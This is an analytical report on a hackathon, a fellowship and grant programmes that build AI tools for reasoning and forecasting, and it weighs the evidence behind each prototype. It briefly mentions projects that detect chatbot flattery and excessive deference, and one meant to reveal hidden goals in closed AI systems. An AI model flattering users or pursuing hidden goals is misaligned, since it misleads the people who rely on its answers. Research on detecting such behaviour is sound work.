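Stuhlmüller was right about the general direction, but programming wasn't the main difficulty for every team. For Question Generator, Manifund Eval and Squaretable, the judges or the builder doubted the quality of the language model's output, while the interfaces mostly earned praise. Making software easier to write helps with the interface, but it doesn't help a builder judge whether a forecasting question is worth asking or whether a commute deserves a 4 or a 5.

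In early 2025, a good demonstration was evidence that its builder was a capable programmer, since they had got a new program working in a day. It is much weaker evidence of programming skill now that AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A demonstration still shows that the idea is definite enough to build and that current models can produce plausible results on the examples shown. It may also show the builder's taste in choosing a problem and noticing poor answers. It was never good evidence that the tool works on unfamiliar cases, and it was even weaker evidence that the tool helps its users.

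Judges could learn more by bringing their own examples. Testing the retraction detector on two or three papers its team hadn't seen would probably have exposed its trouble with dates. A judge facing a real decision could have tried Squaretable and seen whether it changed their mind for a good reason. Such checks take minutes, and they become more useful as polished demonstrations become easier to produce.

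### The case for hackathons, and the organisers' regrets

Chen had argued for a hackathon because hackathons encourage people to take risks and force them to build. He thought grants or fellowships could come later.

Manifold hosts notes that continue the conversations from the hackathon. The writers thought that finding money was less of a problem than in other young fields, given the interest from funders such as FLF. They thought the field lacked projects ready to use the money and, above all, founders. If so, a cheap event that attracts capable people and lets them show what they can do is a sensible first step. The writers described hackathons as a small competition that sorts people and projects, and as a gym where people exercise their "building" muscles.

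But the event mostly attracted people the organisers already knew. Manifund had hoped to find newcomers and was disappointed that two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, though it treated this partly as a joke about how good Elicit's staff are. Even if the judging was fair, giving a prize to a co-host's employees is not much use for discovering talent. One reader interested in the field wrote that they had never heard of the event and that the organisers should have advertised it more.

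The organisers would also have preferred 15 to 20 entries instead of the ten or so they received. They saw that a wider invitation might lower the average standard, but suggested that this might not matter if most of the value comes from a few successful projects. Their reasoning holds in a simple example. If nine entries each have a 2% chance of becoming a tool that lasts, there is a 17% chance of getting at least one such tool. Adding eleven weaker entries, each with a 1% chance, raises that to 25%, even though the average entry is worse.

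A standout project is worth little, though, if nobody recognises it or develops it further. The judges saw all nine demonstrations in about an hour and found it hard to give good verdicts or feedback after a short look and a few questions. To reduce the influence of showmanship, the organisers considered giving judges and the audience more time to try the projects, and opening the vote to the public. More time would address the problem directly, but a public vote might make it worse, since voters who have only watched a presentation have even less reason than the judges to look beyond the quality of the presentation.

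No project had a clear path to regular use after the event. The organisers called this a standard problem with hackathons, especially when no company is running the event to improve its own product. The retraction detector had a better chance than most because there was some interest in building it into Elicit. Sharing the code would have helped outsiders continue other projects, but the published account links to source code for only two of the nine, Symphronesis and the retraction detector. Chen wished every team had shared its code and said he might make a future event open source.

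The Manifold notes also express doubt about what follows a hackathon, because events where teams start from scratch don't have a great record of producing finished products or startups. The notes suggest an "evaluathon", where participants would spend the day improving a tool's measured quality. In the notes' view, most hackathon projects connect an interesting dataset to an interface, and improving the results is a different kind of work.

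This would suit the retraction detector. One group could collect 50 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of stated errors, and 50 similar papers that had stood up to scrutiny. Other teams could then compete to catch the most errors with the fewest false alarms on papers the organisers had kept hidden until the end. The contest would be less entertaining to watch, and it would measure the tool rather than its effect on readers. But it would give a later team a score to beat, which none of the nine demonstrations did.

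Manifund was very happy with the event and thought almost every project was a worthwhile exploration. Stuhlmüller said he would "definitely co-host again". The strongest support for their view is that it took only $10,000 in prizes and a modest amount of organising time to learn which ideas people wanted to build and to bring together much of a very small field. The event was much less successful at finding new people or starting lasting projects, and another hackathon with the same format would probably have the same weaknesses.

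### Later hackathons

Apart Research, which organises hackathons and fellowships on AI safety, has run larger events on related subjects, including one in January 2026 on detecting and resisting manipulation by AI systems. More than 500 people took part and submitted 70 projects from 26 countries. That is about one project for every seven people, compared with one for every four at Mox.

According to Apart Research's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, the top teams would share only $2,000 in cash, but they could also develop their projects through Apart's fellowship and present them at a workshop in Paris that February. This gave winners a way to continue after the event. It favours research over products, however, because a workshop can bring a team useful criticism and collaborators but seldom brings regular users.

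Apart Research has also organised an event on predicting the course of AI development, *Hackathon*, where it invited participants to build forecasting models, ways to test them, and tools for exploring scenarios and measuring uncertainty. Forecasting suits the format better than most kinds of reasoning, because teams can test a model on past questions during the event and later compare its predictions with what happened.

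In October 2025, a student team won a hackathon at the University of Florida with Plato's Cave, which is based on a similar idea to the retraction detector. It uses AI agents to check research papers and keeps a person involved. The judges liked its approach to scientific integrity, according to the University of Florida's *UF student hackers enter ‘Plato’s Cave’ for first-place win* (2025). The person involved could catch an obvious mistake, such as the one about the date, if they check the system's reasons as well as its score.

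## What the Future of Life Foundation's fellows built

FLF's first fellowship ended on 3 October 2025. The fellows' projects ranged from a forecasting market that runs on written arguments to a system for getting fake intimate images taken down.

Over the 12 weeks, fellows first read, discussed and looked for ideas, then built prototypes, and finally polished their work to present at a closing demo day. This closely followed the plan in the Future of Life Foundation's announcement. Ben Goldhaber, who had helped write the hackathon's list of ideas, directed the program, and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit was one of its advisers.

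The fullest account of the cohort is the Longterm Wiki's page on the FLF fellowship. The wiki is partly machine-written, so its figures are less reliable than FLF's own records would be. The page reports 30 fellows and more than 25 projects, and lists 23 talks from demo day. These totals roughly match the names on the page, where 29 people appear beside projects and 28 of them gave a talk, alone or jointly.

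Not every project was a prototype. One talk covered ways to govern worker-owned startups, and another presented a general framework for using AI in group collaboration. Six people each took part in two talks, so some projects had only part of a fellow's time. The wiki's estimate for the total cost of stipends and operations is $1 million to $2 million, or $40,000 to $80,000 for each of 25 projects.

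| Prototype | Builder | Purpose | What the fellow produced | Before the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation Markets | Siddarth Srinivasan | Forecasting from written reasons | Live demonstration and a paper | Published theory |
| Deep Future | Gordon Brander | Scenario planning | Working prototype | No known version |
| Chord | Alex Bleakley | Group decisions | Online demonstration | No known version |
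| Updraft | Robert Gordon | Group brainstorming | Online tool | No known version |
| Negotiation Station | Kai Sandbrink | Mediation | Demo-day talk | No known version |
| Confidence Interval | Vaughn Tan | Strengthening one's own argument | Working prototype with 44 student and teacher testers | Paper worksheets |
| Society Library pipeline | Jamie Joyce | Mapping disputes | Report of more than 600 pages | Existing organisation |
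| Evidentry | Agita Pasaribu | Verifying and removing fake images | Verification system | No known version |
| Sentinel | Nuño Sempere | Watching for global risks | Several monitoring tools | Existing organisation |

Like the hackathon's demonstrations, a demo-day talk can show that someone can build the tool, but not that it helps users reason or that they would choose it over a chatbot they already have. The talk also shows that a capable person cared enough about the idea to spend up to three months on it. The funders in the audience usually aren't the intended users, so they may admire a negotiation tool that no diplomat would use. But 12 weeks is long enough to find some users before demo day, and at least one fellow did.

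### A market in arguments

On an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Traders don't have to explain their reasoning. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, had earlier proposed a "deliberative market" that would encourage them to explain it. The proposal was meant to keep the accuracy of markets while avoiding the main danger of group discussion, which is that it can push people to extremes.

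Siddarth Srinivasan had worked on the theory behind Deliberation Markets before he built it during the fellowship. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) pointed out that no known mechanism gave people an incentive to explain their beliefs. They blamed a common simplification in economic models, the assumption that each person's information is independent of everyone else's given the truth, because explanations add nothing under that assumption.

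Two analysts might each start at 50% and conclude that a bill has a 70% chance of passing. If they found separate evidence, each analyst's odds are 7 to 3, and multiplying these gives 49 to 9, or a combined estimate of 84%. If they both read the same newspaper report, there is only one piece of evidence and the combined estimate stays at 70%. The analysts' numbers are the same in both cases, but a sentence of explanation from each would show a reader which case applies.

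Participants in Srinivasan's prototype write their reasons instead of buying contracts. Language models assess the reasoning, turn it into a probability and trade on the result. According to the Longterm Wiki's FLF page, one well-reasoned argument moved the market from 32% to 65% in a live demonstration.

The jump shows that the software responds to arguments, but not that 65% was the better estimate, since a fluent argument containing an invented fact might have moved the price just as far. Srinivasan could test this by running the market on many questions, checking whether the forecasts became more accurate after each argument, and planting some false arguments to see how the models handled them.

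Such a market also needs a rule for paying people whose arguments move the price. A well-known candidate is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised and which Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, adapted for a related design. Under Hanson's rule, a trader who moves the probability from *p* to *q* receives:

- *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens
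- *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *b* sets the size of the stakes. If Deliberation Markets used this rule with *b* at 100, the author of the argument in the demonstration would gain 71 points if the event happened and lose 66 if it didn't.

The rule rewards honesty when traders set the market's probability themselves. Someone who believes the chance is 45% can expect to gain about 4 points by moving the market from 32% to 45%, but to lose about 5 by moving it to 65%. On Deliberation Markets, however, a language model sets the probability. An honest person who thinks the chance is 45% might write a good argument and still expect to lose points because the model overreacts and moves the market to 65%. Under any payment rule, the incentives can only be as good as the model's judgement of reasons.

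Hossain and colleagues see a different limit in Srinivasan's approach. A market that accepts only explanations leaves out people who can't easily put their reasons into words, and people who have no new information but draw a different conclusion from what everyone already knows. The alternative design accepts a probability, a piece of evidence or both, so people who don't want to explain themselves can use it as an ordinary prediction market.

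It can also settle questions that no future event will resolve, such as which of two AI models is better at a task. Once traders have submitted a set number of pieces of evidence, the market calculates the share that supports each answer. It then draws an answer at random, giving better-supported answers a higher chance. The random draw limits what anyone can gain by holding back a single inconvenient piece of evidence, but it also means the weaker answer sometimes wins.

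Srinivasan had tackled the same difficulty with a market that has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast and pays earlier participants according to how well their forecasts match the last one. With a 10% chance of closing each time, it would collect ten forecasts on average. Hossain and colleagues prefer to settle the question with evidence that outsiders can inspect rather than with another forecast. They propose a language model as the default judge of that evidence, and traders who disagree with its verdict can put up money to dispute it.

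### Scenario planning in 15 minutes

Gordon Brander's Deep Future is an AI agent for scenario planning, a method that the US military and the research organisation RAND developed during the Cold War. Planners describe several possible futures and look for a strategy that would work tolerably well in all of them.

Brander divides the method into seven stages in Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, a post in his newsletter. A city that is thinking of building a new port terminal might go through them like this:

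1. The planners choose a question and a date, such as how much cargo the port will handle in 2040.
2. They collect facts, trends and the names of the main actors, including rival ports and shipping companies.
3. They rank these forces by impact and uncertainty, and look for ways in which one strengthens another.
4. They pick two forces that are both powerful and uncertain, perhaps trade barriers and the growth of local manufacturing. Each could be high or low, which gives four possible futures.
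5. They describe each future in detail, including how the shipping companies would behave in it.
6. They list early signs that one of these futures is arriving, and check for them regularly.
7. They look for a plan that holds up in all four, such as a terminal that the city can build in stages.

Brander wrote that the agent could complete in 15 minutes a strategic analysis that would otherwise take several days. His prototypes could help a user define the question, identify forces, analyse how they connect and reach recommendations. In the demonstration described on the Longterm Wiki's FLF page, the agent found 38 forces affecting how AI agents would transform the web by 2030. It also wrote a report covering opportunities, threats and early warning signs.

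The fourth stage crosses pairs of forces, and each pair gives four futures. With 38 forces, there are 703 possible pairs and 2,812 possible futures. A workshop can cover only a few of these. An AI agent could develop far more, but someone still has to decide which ones deserve attention, and that choice may require more judgement than writing them up.

Brander was still planning continuous monitoring, in which agents would read the news, update the scenarios and alert the user to an early warning sign. He also expected agents to explore thousands of scenarios. Squishy Computer's later post *Strategy in four worlds* describes this as the purpose of the tool he was still building.

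Brander admitted that the early results were "not as good as an experienced facilitator". He thought speed could make up for this, because people would use scenarios more often and for more questions. He also pointed out that users could trace an assumption back to the facts and trends the agent started from. This is an advantage over a consultant's finished report, but users who want an answer in 15 minutes may not check where each of the 38 forces came from.

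A reader of Forethought's newsletter with experience in scenario planning raised the more basic objection that much of its benefit comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If software did this for them, the reader argued, decision-makers might lose the skill and feel less connected to future generations. They might also accept a narrow set of options that didn't draw on their own knowledge of the situation. The British civil service trains many officials in these methods, and an organisation that automated the work might stop paying for the training.

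The reply was that tools should help people do much more scenario planning themselves, and that Brander held a similar view. The reader agreed with the aim but wondered whether busy organisations would use the time saved for more planning or for something else. That is the right doubt, and Brander could settle it only by watching what a few organisations did with the tool over several months, not by producing better scenarios. A quicker test could compare the tool's reports with those of the AI research assistants Brander already compares it to. If experienced planners couldn't tell them apart, the seven stages would be adding little to the report.

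### Group decisions and negotiation

Alex Bleakley's Chord aims to help groups make better decisions faster by using AI to run conversations in parallel. Meetings are slow partly because only one person can speak at a time. In an hour-long meeting of eight people, each speaks for seven and a half minutes on average. If all eight give their views at the same time, the group has 80 minutes of contributions after ten minutes.

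Nobody hears the whole discussion, so the AI must choose what to pass on. If it leaves out one person's objection, the others can't be persuaded by it. A meeting is slower, but it gives everyone the same chance to notice the objection. Bleakley presented Chord at demo day, and the project later led to a company called Sylience.

In Robert Gordon's Updraft, participants and an AI place ideas on a shared canvas, group related ones and develop them in real time. Everyone can see how the AI has grouped the ideas, so a participant who thinks it has confused two different proposals can object. The layout may still influence the discussion, since people tend to treat ideas they see side by side as alike. Updraft is one of several connected experiments, including the tools Winnow and Prune. It isn't on the list of demo-day talks, which includes Gordon for his work on a bot that writes fact-checking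 notes.

Researchers could test both tools with a standard type of experiment on group discussion, in which each member receives a different part of the information the group needs to find the best option. They could compare how often groups find it with Chord, with Updraft and with an ordinary shared document. Asking participants whether they liked the tool wouldn't be enough, because people can enjoy a discussion that leads to a bad decision.

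Four fellows built a more conventional product, Pivotal, which uses several AI agents to help teams with scheduling, action items and keeping track of what their organisation knows. It connects to software the team already uses. Many companies sell tools for these tasks, so Pivotal is hard to justify with Forethought's argument that charities should fill the gaps the market leaves.

That argument is much stronger for Kai Sandbrink's Negotiation Station. Sandbrink, who also worked on Pivotal, wants AI tools to act as trusted mediators in high-stakes negotiations between countries or companies. Such a product has few buyers, and the benefits of a better treaty go mostly to people who would never pay for the software.

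A mediator is most useful when the two sides care about different things. For example, two countries might be negotiating over how often inspectors may visit a laboratory and how much notice they must give. Country A values getting its way on frequency at 8 points and on notice at 2, while Country B values them at 3 and 7. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If A decides the frequency and B decides the notice period, A gets 8 and B gets 7.

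Neither country wants to reveal its priorities, because the other could then demand more in return for them. A mediator that learns both sets of priorities in confidence can propose the exchange without disclosing them. Calculating the exchange is trivial, but it is hard for an AI system to work out the priorities from long, guarded conversations. Each side also has a reason to mislead the mediator, for instance by pretending to care about an issue so that it can later concede it in return for something else.

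Both sides must also trust the system. A reader of Forethought's newsletter who had looked at the fellows' presentations thought some of the projects depended on people trusting the models not to be subtly biased. According to the reply, this might indeed hold up some applications, but developers would probably solve part of the problem by changing models or instructions as they went along. The reader worried most that half the public might consider even a perfectly fair model left-wing and the other half might consider it right-wing, and so suggested building a separate model with fully public training data.

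A public record of the training data might not be enough for governments. They would also want to know who could read their confidential positions, so the model would probably have to run on computers that neither the other side nor a foreign company controls. Mediation between countries was therefore a distant aim for a 12-week project. A first test could have students play the two sides and check whether the tool helps them find more exchanges like the one above than they find alone, without favouring either side.

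### Questions instead of answers

Vaughn Tan's Confidence Interval is for people who have an opinion but only a thin argument for it. Tan teaches at universities and advises governments and companies. He thinks people are getting worse at subjective reasoning (reasoning about what is valuable, not just what is true) and that AI tools are speeding up the decline. In *Confidence Interval*, Tan (2025) gives the example of Boeing, where different parts of the company had conflicting ideas of good performance, such as producing more aircraft, complying with rules or controlling costs. He connects this conflict to the 737 MAX disasters.

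The tool leads users through the steps of an argument and uses AI only as a "Socratic mirror" that questions them and leaves the judgements to them. For example, a student might write that her university should close its smallest departments because they are inefficient. The tool could ask what she means by inefficient, and why efficiency matters more than a wide choice of subjects. She would answer, revise her claim and get more questions. If she asked an ordinary chatbot to improve the paragraph, it would probably write the definition and the reasons for her, and she could hand them in without deciding whether she agreed.

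Tan calls the work of deciding what matters "meaningmaking" and thinks that only people should do it. Commoncog, a website on business expertise, has turned his idea into a rule: "Do NOT outsource your subjective value judgments to an AI". The rule allows exceptions if people state their reason. Of all the fellows' projects, Tan's comes closest to the Cosmos Institute's idea of autonomy.

It also had one of the longest histories, as Tan had worked on the problem for about three years and had been testing methods since late 2024. He began with pen and paper because he could change a worksheet faster than software, even during a session. Teams working on strategy for public utilities and economic development tried the early versions. Tan reports that they copied the materials for their own use and that participants asked for more workshops. *Designing AI tools that support critical thinking*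 describes another pen-and-paper version, which Tan tested with first-year undergraduates. FLF then supported the final tests and an AI version that students could use by themselves.

By the time Tan presented his slides, 44 people from educational institutions had tried the tool. More than 95% wanted their institution to provide it, which is at least 42 people if everyone answered. Students and instructors reported better work and said the tool saved time, about 60 minutes per student for the instructor and 45 minutes for each student.

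This is better evidence than a demonstration, because the testers had a real use for the tool. But the savings are the testers' own estimates, and people who agree to try a new tool may be unusually keen on it. Students can also say they want their university to provide a tool without having to pay for it. Government strategy groups, consultancies and startups were testing it as well. One of these testers offered to buy access for middle managers if Tan made a custom version, which is stronger evidence of demand than the students' interest, though it is not a sale.

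Tan's worksheets would make a good baseline. He could give one group of students the worksheet, another the AI version and a third an ordinary chatbot, and have teachers mark the arguments without knowing which tool each student had used. If the worksheet did as well as the AI version, the benefit would come from the sequence of questions, and universities could provide it for the cost of printing. All three groups could also write a second argument without help, to show whether they had learned to reason better or had only produced one better argument.

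The prototype was fully working by the end, though users had to request access. Tan was looking for more institutions to test it, for people to develop it with him and for funders to subsidise access.

### Mapping disputes and verifying images

Confidence Interval works on one person's argument, while Jamie Joyce's organisation, the Society Library, maps the arguments on all sides of a public dispute. During the fellowship, Joyce built a semi-automated pipeline for processing information and used it to produce a report of more than 600 pages that presents several viewpoints on complex government events.

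To map a dispute, a researcher usually collects sources, extracts their claims, merges duplicates, and attaches evidence and objections to each claim. Language models can do much of the extracting and merging, while people check the results. Merging can introduce errors that are hard to notice. "The agency knew about the leak" and "the agency should have known about the leak" are almost the same sentence, but only the first suggests a cover-up. Software that merged them would attach evidence of carelessness to an accusation of dishonesty.

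The report's length is also a problem, since 600 pages take 20 hours to read at two minutes a page. FLF wants tools that improve understanding by more than they complicate the world, and a report this long meets that standard only if readers can quickly find the part they need. Joyce may have found another use for the material that avoids this problem, because language models can easily process 600 pages. She was researching whether structured collections of claims and evidence could be used to test how well these models seek the truth.

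Two other projects covered parts of the same task. Matthew Brooks, Emma Kumleben and Niki Dupuis used language models to map opinions and detect polarisation, and built a semi-automated argument mapper. Herbie Bradley measured how well models could correct and expand Wikipedia articles. Correcting errors is easier to test than mapping a dispute, because a researcher can insert a known mistake and see whether the model finds it.

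Evidentry, by Agita Pasaribu, deals with the narrower factual question of whether an intimate image is an AI-generated fake. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) describes the systems survivors use to report such images to online platforms as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome. Evidentry would connect survivors, platforms and regulators. It combines the results of several detection programs and gives the parties a common procedure for verifying an image and having it removed. Its stated benefit is cutting removal time from days to minutes.

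Combining detectors can help a great deal if they make different mistakes. If three detectors each catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of real images, and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches about 97% of fakes and wrongly flags about 3% of real images. If all three were trained on the same data and fail on the same images, the vote is no better than one detector.

Better detection may not save much time, however. Real intimate images shared without consent should come down too, so platforms shouldn't leave an image up because it was judged real. The delay also depends on how platforms handle reports. Harlan and Jo argue that the burden will stay on survivors unless platforms change their design. Evidentry could reach its target of minutes only if platforms accepted its verification and acted on it at once. Getting them to agree is harder than building the software, and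 a 12-week fellowship leaves little time for it.

### Projects that were already under way

Sentinel, which Nuño Sempere founded before the fellowship, looks for early signs of global catastrophes. Its tools include a monitoring system called the Eye of Sauron, automated reports from Twitter, and forecasting software that uses HDBSCAN to group related items. This algorithm puts items that lie close together in the same cluster, without requiring the number of clusters in advance, and labels isolated items as noise.

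This lets a small team handle a large volume of information. Three hundred posts about one outbreak can become a single item for a forecaster to assess. But the algorithm could set aside the first report of a new danger because it may not resemble any other item that day. Unless someone looks through the isolated items, the system will be best at finding risks that many people are already discussing.

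Sentinel is missing from the list of demo-day talks, but its presence in the cohort affects how much credit the fellowship deserves. Polis 2.0, a system for finding out what large groups think, also grew out of an existing platform. FLF was sensible to admit people who had spent years on a problem, because they could start building at once and had a better idea of who might use the result. But their earlier work means that a funder can't treat everything shown in October as the product of 12 weeks' work.

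It is fairer to judge each project by what it gained between July and October. Tan went from worksheets to software that students could use alone, and Srinivasan turned a theory into a market that people could try. The fellowship's contribution to Sentinel is much harder to separate from work that Sempere would have done anyway.

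## What the Cosmos grants have paid for

The Cosmos Institute has backed far more projects than FLF, but has given each one much less money. Its first grants, in autumn 2024, paid for essays and art as well as software. By 2026, most of its grants went to user tools or tests of AI systems.

### From essays to benchmarks

Cosmos Institute announced a first general cohort of 19 projects when it launched the grants. About half were essays, lectures, interviews or other writing and teaching. *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants* added 25 more projects, with several essayists and a podcaster among the recipients. The first truth-seeking cohort followed in August 2025, and Cosmos Institute accepted 15 other people that month through its general track and its Oxford seminar.

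| Announced | Group | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | First general cohort | 19 | A game in which players grow real organisms |
| Around the end of 2024 | Second general cohort | 25 | A tool for analysing how students learn together |
| August 2025 | First truth-seeking cohort | 27 | A tournament for chatbots, with people as judges |
| August 2025 | General track and Oxford seminar | 14 | Research on how AI affects critical thinking at universities |
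| Late 2025 | Second truth-seeking cohort, with some general grants | 20 | A search engine for evidence and counter-claims |
| 2026 | Autonomy (40), truth-seeking (33) and Oxford seminar (7) | 80 | A voice examiner that makes users defend their ideas |

The table counts projects, so the 24 builders in the second truth-seeking cohort appear as 20 projects. The groups add up to 105 projects before 2026, which fits Cosmos Institute's statement in late 2025 that it had backed more than 100. The 2026 cohort adds 80 projects, bringing the total to 185. None of those 80 is a series of essays or lectures.

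### Priori

A chatbot makes many choices that its user never sees. Priori lists them beside the answer as controls that the user can adjust, according to Cosmos Institute. Suppose a man asks whether his mother should move into a care home. The chatbot may put her safety ahead of her wish to stay in her own house, assume that the family can afford the fees, and use a reassuring tone. If he gives more weight to her wishes, he may get a different recommendation and see that the first one depended on an assumption he hadn't made.

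Steven Molotnikov apparently built Priori with a grant that Cosmos Institute had listed for a different project, Perplex, which would use open models to reveal hidden goals in closed AI systems. The change fits Cosmos's habit of choosing people as much as ideas. Molotnikov has since accepted a Cosmos fellowship to study AI that is "steerable, faithful, and complementary".

The controls help only if they match what actually shaped the answer, which is hard to ensure because a language model can easily produce a plausible list of assumptions that omits the important one. A developer could test each control by moving it from one extreme to the other. If moving the control for the mother's wishes never changes the recommendation about the care home, that control probably does nothing. But this test can't find an assumption that is missing from the list, and the AI still decides what goes on it.

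People seem to notice more when a tool shows them an AI system's hidden decisions. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), users of a similar tool said they were surprised by how much the AI had decided without being told to. One agreed with the final result but realised that they had not made the smaller decisions themselves. These comments show greater awareness, which is a necessary first step, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision as a result.

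Molotnikov and Cathy Fang, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, are working on a study of how Priori affects autonomy. Fang has her own Cosmos grant for Mirai, which uses an AI version of a person's voice to challenge their assumptions. She was also first author of a randomised trial, conducted with OpenAI, on how chatbots affect users psychologically and socially. Cosmos has not announced any results from the Priori study.

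The study will need to measure more than whether users feel in control. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared AI agents that always ask for permission with agents that ask only when the risk is high. People felt more in control with the second kind, although they had less direct oversight. A better test of Priori would give people advice based on an assumption they have already said they reject. The researchers could then compare how many people notice and correct the assumption when using Priori and when using an ordinary chatbot.

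### Thought Refractor

Cheng-Wei Hu's Thought Refractor turns any text into step-by-step breakdowns, tables, flowcharts, concept maps, timelines and other visual forms instead of a summary. A reader can move between them to see an argument from different angles.

For example, an article might argue that charging people to drive into a city will reduce traffic and speed up the buses, which will persuade more people to leave their cars at home. A flowchart would show that the argument forms a loop, since fewer cars make the buses faster still. A table of the effects on drivers, bus passengers and shops would have an empty cell for shops if the article never mentioned them. Readers could easily miss the loop and the omission in several pages of prose.

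Drawing a diagram also forces the AI to settle things that the text leaves open. If the article says that bus use rose "after" the charge began, the timeline can safely repeat this, but a flowchart needs an arrow, which readers will take to mean that the charge caused the rise. Comparing the views may expose such a mistake, but not if the model misread the article and repeated the error in every view.

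Hu, a former engineer on Google's NotebookLM, later founded Wondering, a learning startup that uses the same conversion. This suggests that he saw a product in it. A researcher could test whether the diagrams improve understanding by planting a flaw in an argument and comparing how many readers find it with the diagrams, with a summary and with the text alone.

### MoSaIC

Caitlin Morris built MoSaIC (Methods for Social and Individual Curiosity) at the MIT Media Lab to study what people gain from learning together. In *Social Tinkering*, she worries that solitary work with AI tools removes useful struggle. For example, a beginner who asks an AI tool for an interactive picture gets 30 lines of working code without understanding why they work, and misses the errors they would have learned from by drawing a circle on the screen and then trying to make it move. She also argues that when two people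 learn together, one person's open confusion can make the other more curious.

MoSaIC looks for such moments in recorded conversations. It divides a conversation into segments and labels each one for curiosity and for features such as questions, explanations and disagreement. For instance, "Why did you do it that way?" would count as social curiosity, or interest in another person's reasoning. Simple language software on the researcher's own computer handles about three-quarters of the segments. When its confidence falls below 0.6, it sends the segment, without the surrounding conversation, to a large language model. Researchers then compare the labels with what the learners reported about the session.

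In *When Peers Outperform AI (and When They Don't)*, Morris and Maes (2026) checked this method against people's ratings of 450 segments. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for whether a segment expressed curiosity and 0.76 for the type of interaction. Morris reports a lower kappa of about 0.66 for both in *MoSaIC (Social Curiosity)*. Agreement at either level is good enough for finding patterns across many conversations, but too low for grading an individual student.

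Morris and Maes then had 36 undergraduates design transport or communication networks for 30 minutes, 24 of them in pairs and 12 with an AI assistant. They split the paired students into two groups by how highly the students rated the collaboration. The more satisfied group scored 4.00 out of 5 for new ideas and curiosity, compared with 3.10 for the students who used AI. But the less satisfied group scored only 3.18 for confidence in explaining the material, compared with 4.30 for the AI users.

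Comparing only the happier half of the pairs with all the AI users exaggerates the benefit of working with another student. With both halves combined, the paired students average about 3.7 for curiosity, still 0.6 points above the AI users. Morris and Maes say the weaker collaborations did worse than AI on every measure, but these students scored slightly higher than the AI users on curiosity, at 3.36. The study relied on students' own accounts of their learning and didn't test their knowledge of the subject.

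Morris has since finished her PhD. MIT Media Lab's *Caitlin Morris Dissertation Defense* describes a randomised trial in which students engaged more with identical feedback when they thought it came from a person. In another study, high-school students often avoided asking classmates for help because it made them feel vulnerable, not because they thought AI was better. Morris used these findings to design two further prototypes that connect students with each other.

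MoSaIC is therefore a research instrument that helped produce findings about AI and learning. Students don't use it to reason, so its success isn't evidence that a tool preserves anyone's autonomy.

### TLM-1

TLM-1, a language model by Brandon Duderstadt, learns when each text was written, whereas most language models treat all their training text as if it had been written at the same time. To build it, Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, further trained an existing model on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, with a marker for the year in front of each passage. During training, they hid this marker 90% of the time, along with some of the words, and the model had to fill in what was missing. It learned to give the right year 70% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random guess among the 30 years.

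A researcher can then give the model a year and a sentence with a gap, such as "President ___ made a speech today". At first, TLM-1 filled this gap with "Obama" for every year. Duderstadt and Helm corrected the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(word | sentence, year) = P(word | sentence) × P(year | word, sentence) ÷ P(year | sentence)

The first term on the right is how likely the model is to produce a word, regardless of the year. This term caused the bias towards Obama, so they replaced it with an equal chance for each of the four most likely names. Suppose the model gives a sentence about President Clinton a 10% chance of dating from 1995, compared with 3% for Bush and 0.5% each for Obama and Trump. With equal starting chances, Clinton gets 10 parts out of 14, or 71%. If Obama's starting chance were 50 times Clinton's, Obama would beat Clinton by 25 to 10 despite being a poor match for the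 year. After the correction, the model's answers followed each president's term in office.

TLM-1 can also detect changes in a word's meaning from the words that could replace it. In the early 1990s, the substitutes for "cell" included "tissue" and "cage". Later they included "flip" and "smart", because people were writing about phones. Duderstadt and Helm tested the method on 50 words that had gained new meanings, such as "cloud" and "tweet", and on the numbers from one to twenty. The words with new meanings scored far higher for change. But numbers are an easy comparison because hardly any words are as stable. A harder test would use ordinary words, such as "kitchen", whose meaning stays the same while the topics around them change.

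People also have to interpret the trends. TLM-1 became less likely over time to complete "The United States is a ___ country" with "young". Duderstadt and Helm link this to an ageing population, but people who call a country young often mean it was founded recently.

Their paper appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology. *Introducing talkie*, which presents an outside team's language model trained only on text written before 1931, says the work inspired one of the team's tests. TLM-1 might help a historian or a judge avoid reading a modern meaning into an old document, but Duderstadt and Helm have so far tested only the model itself, not whether it helps readers.

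### The 80 projects of 2026

Cosmos Institute published a one-line description of each project in the 2026 cohort. They fall into four groups according to what each project mainly produces:

- **Tools for users** are things that people would use in their own reading, writing, learning, work or decisions.
- **Tests of AI systems** are benchmarks, audits and experiments that measure or monitor what models do, including groups of AI agents.
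- **Studies of people** measure people's judgement, behaviour or work.
- **Other projects** are mostly new models and training methods.

| Main product | Autonomy | Truth-seeking | Oxford seminar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for users | 22 | 8 | 1 | 31 |
| Tests of AI systems | 9 | 16 | 2 | 27 |
| Studies of people | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Other | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| **Total** | **40** | **33** | **7** | **80** |

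Some of these classifications are debatable. Ari Deller's (Human)RationalityBench counts as a study of people because it measures how people form beliefs, although its name suggests a test of AI. Chris Riley's Resilience Harness, which checks conversations with AI for flattery and excessive deference, counts as a test of AI, but people might use it as a tool while they chat. Even if ten more projects counted as tools for users, that group would make up only about half of the cohort.

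The two main tracks pay for different kinds of work. More than half of the autonomy projects are tools for users, while the truth-seeking track has twice as many tests of AI systems as tools. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt's Free Speech Ledger, for instance, will track how models treat lawful but contested speech. Testing AI makes sense if the danger is that millions of people will get the same wrong or slanted answer, but it improves people's reasoning only if developers or users act on the results.

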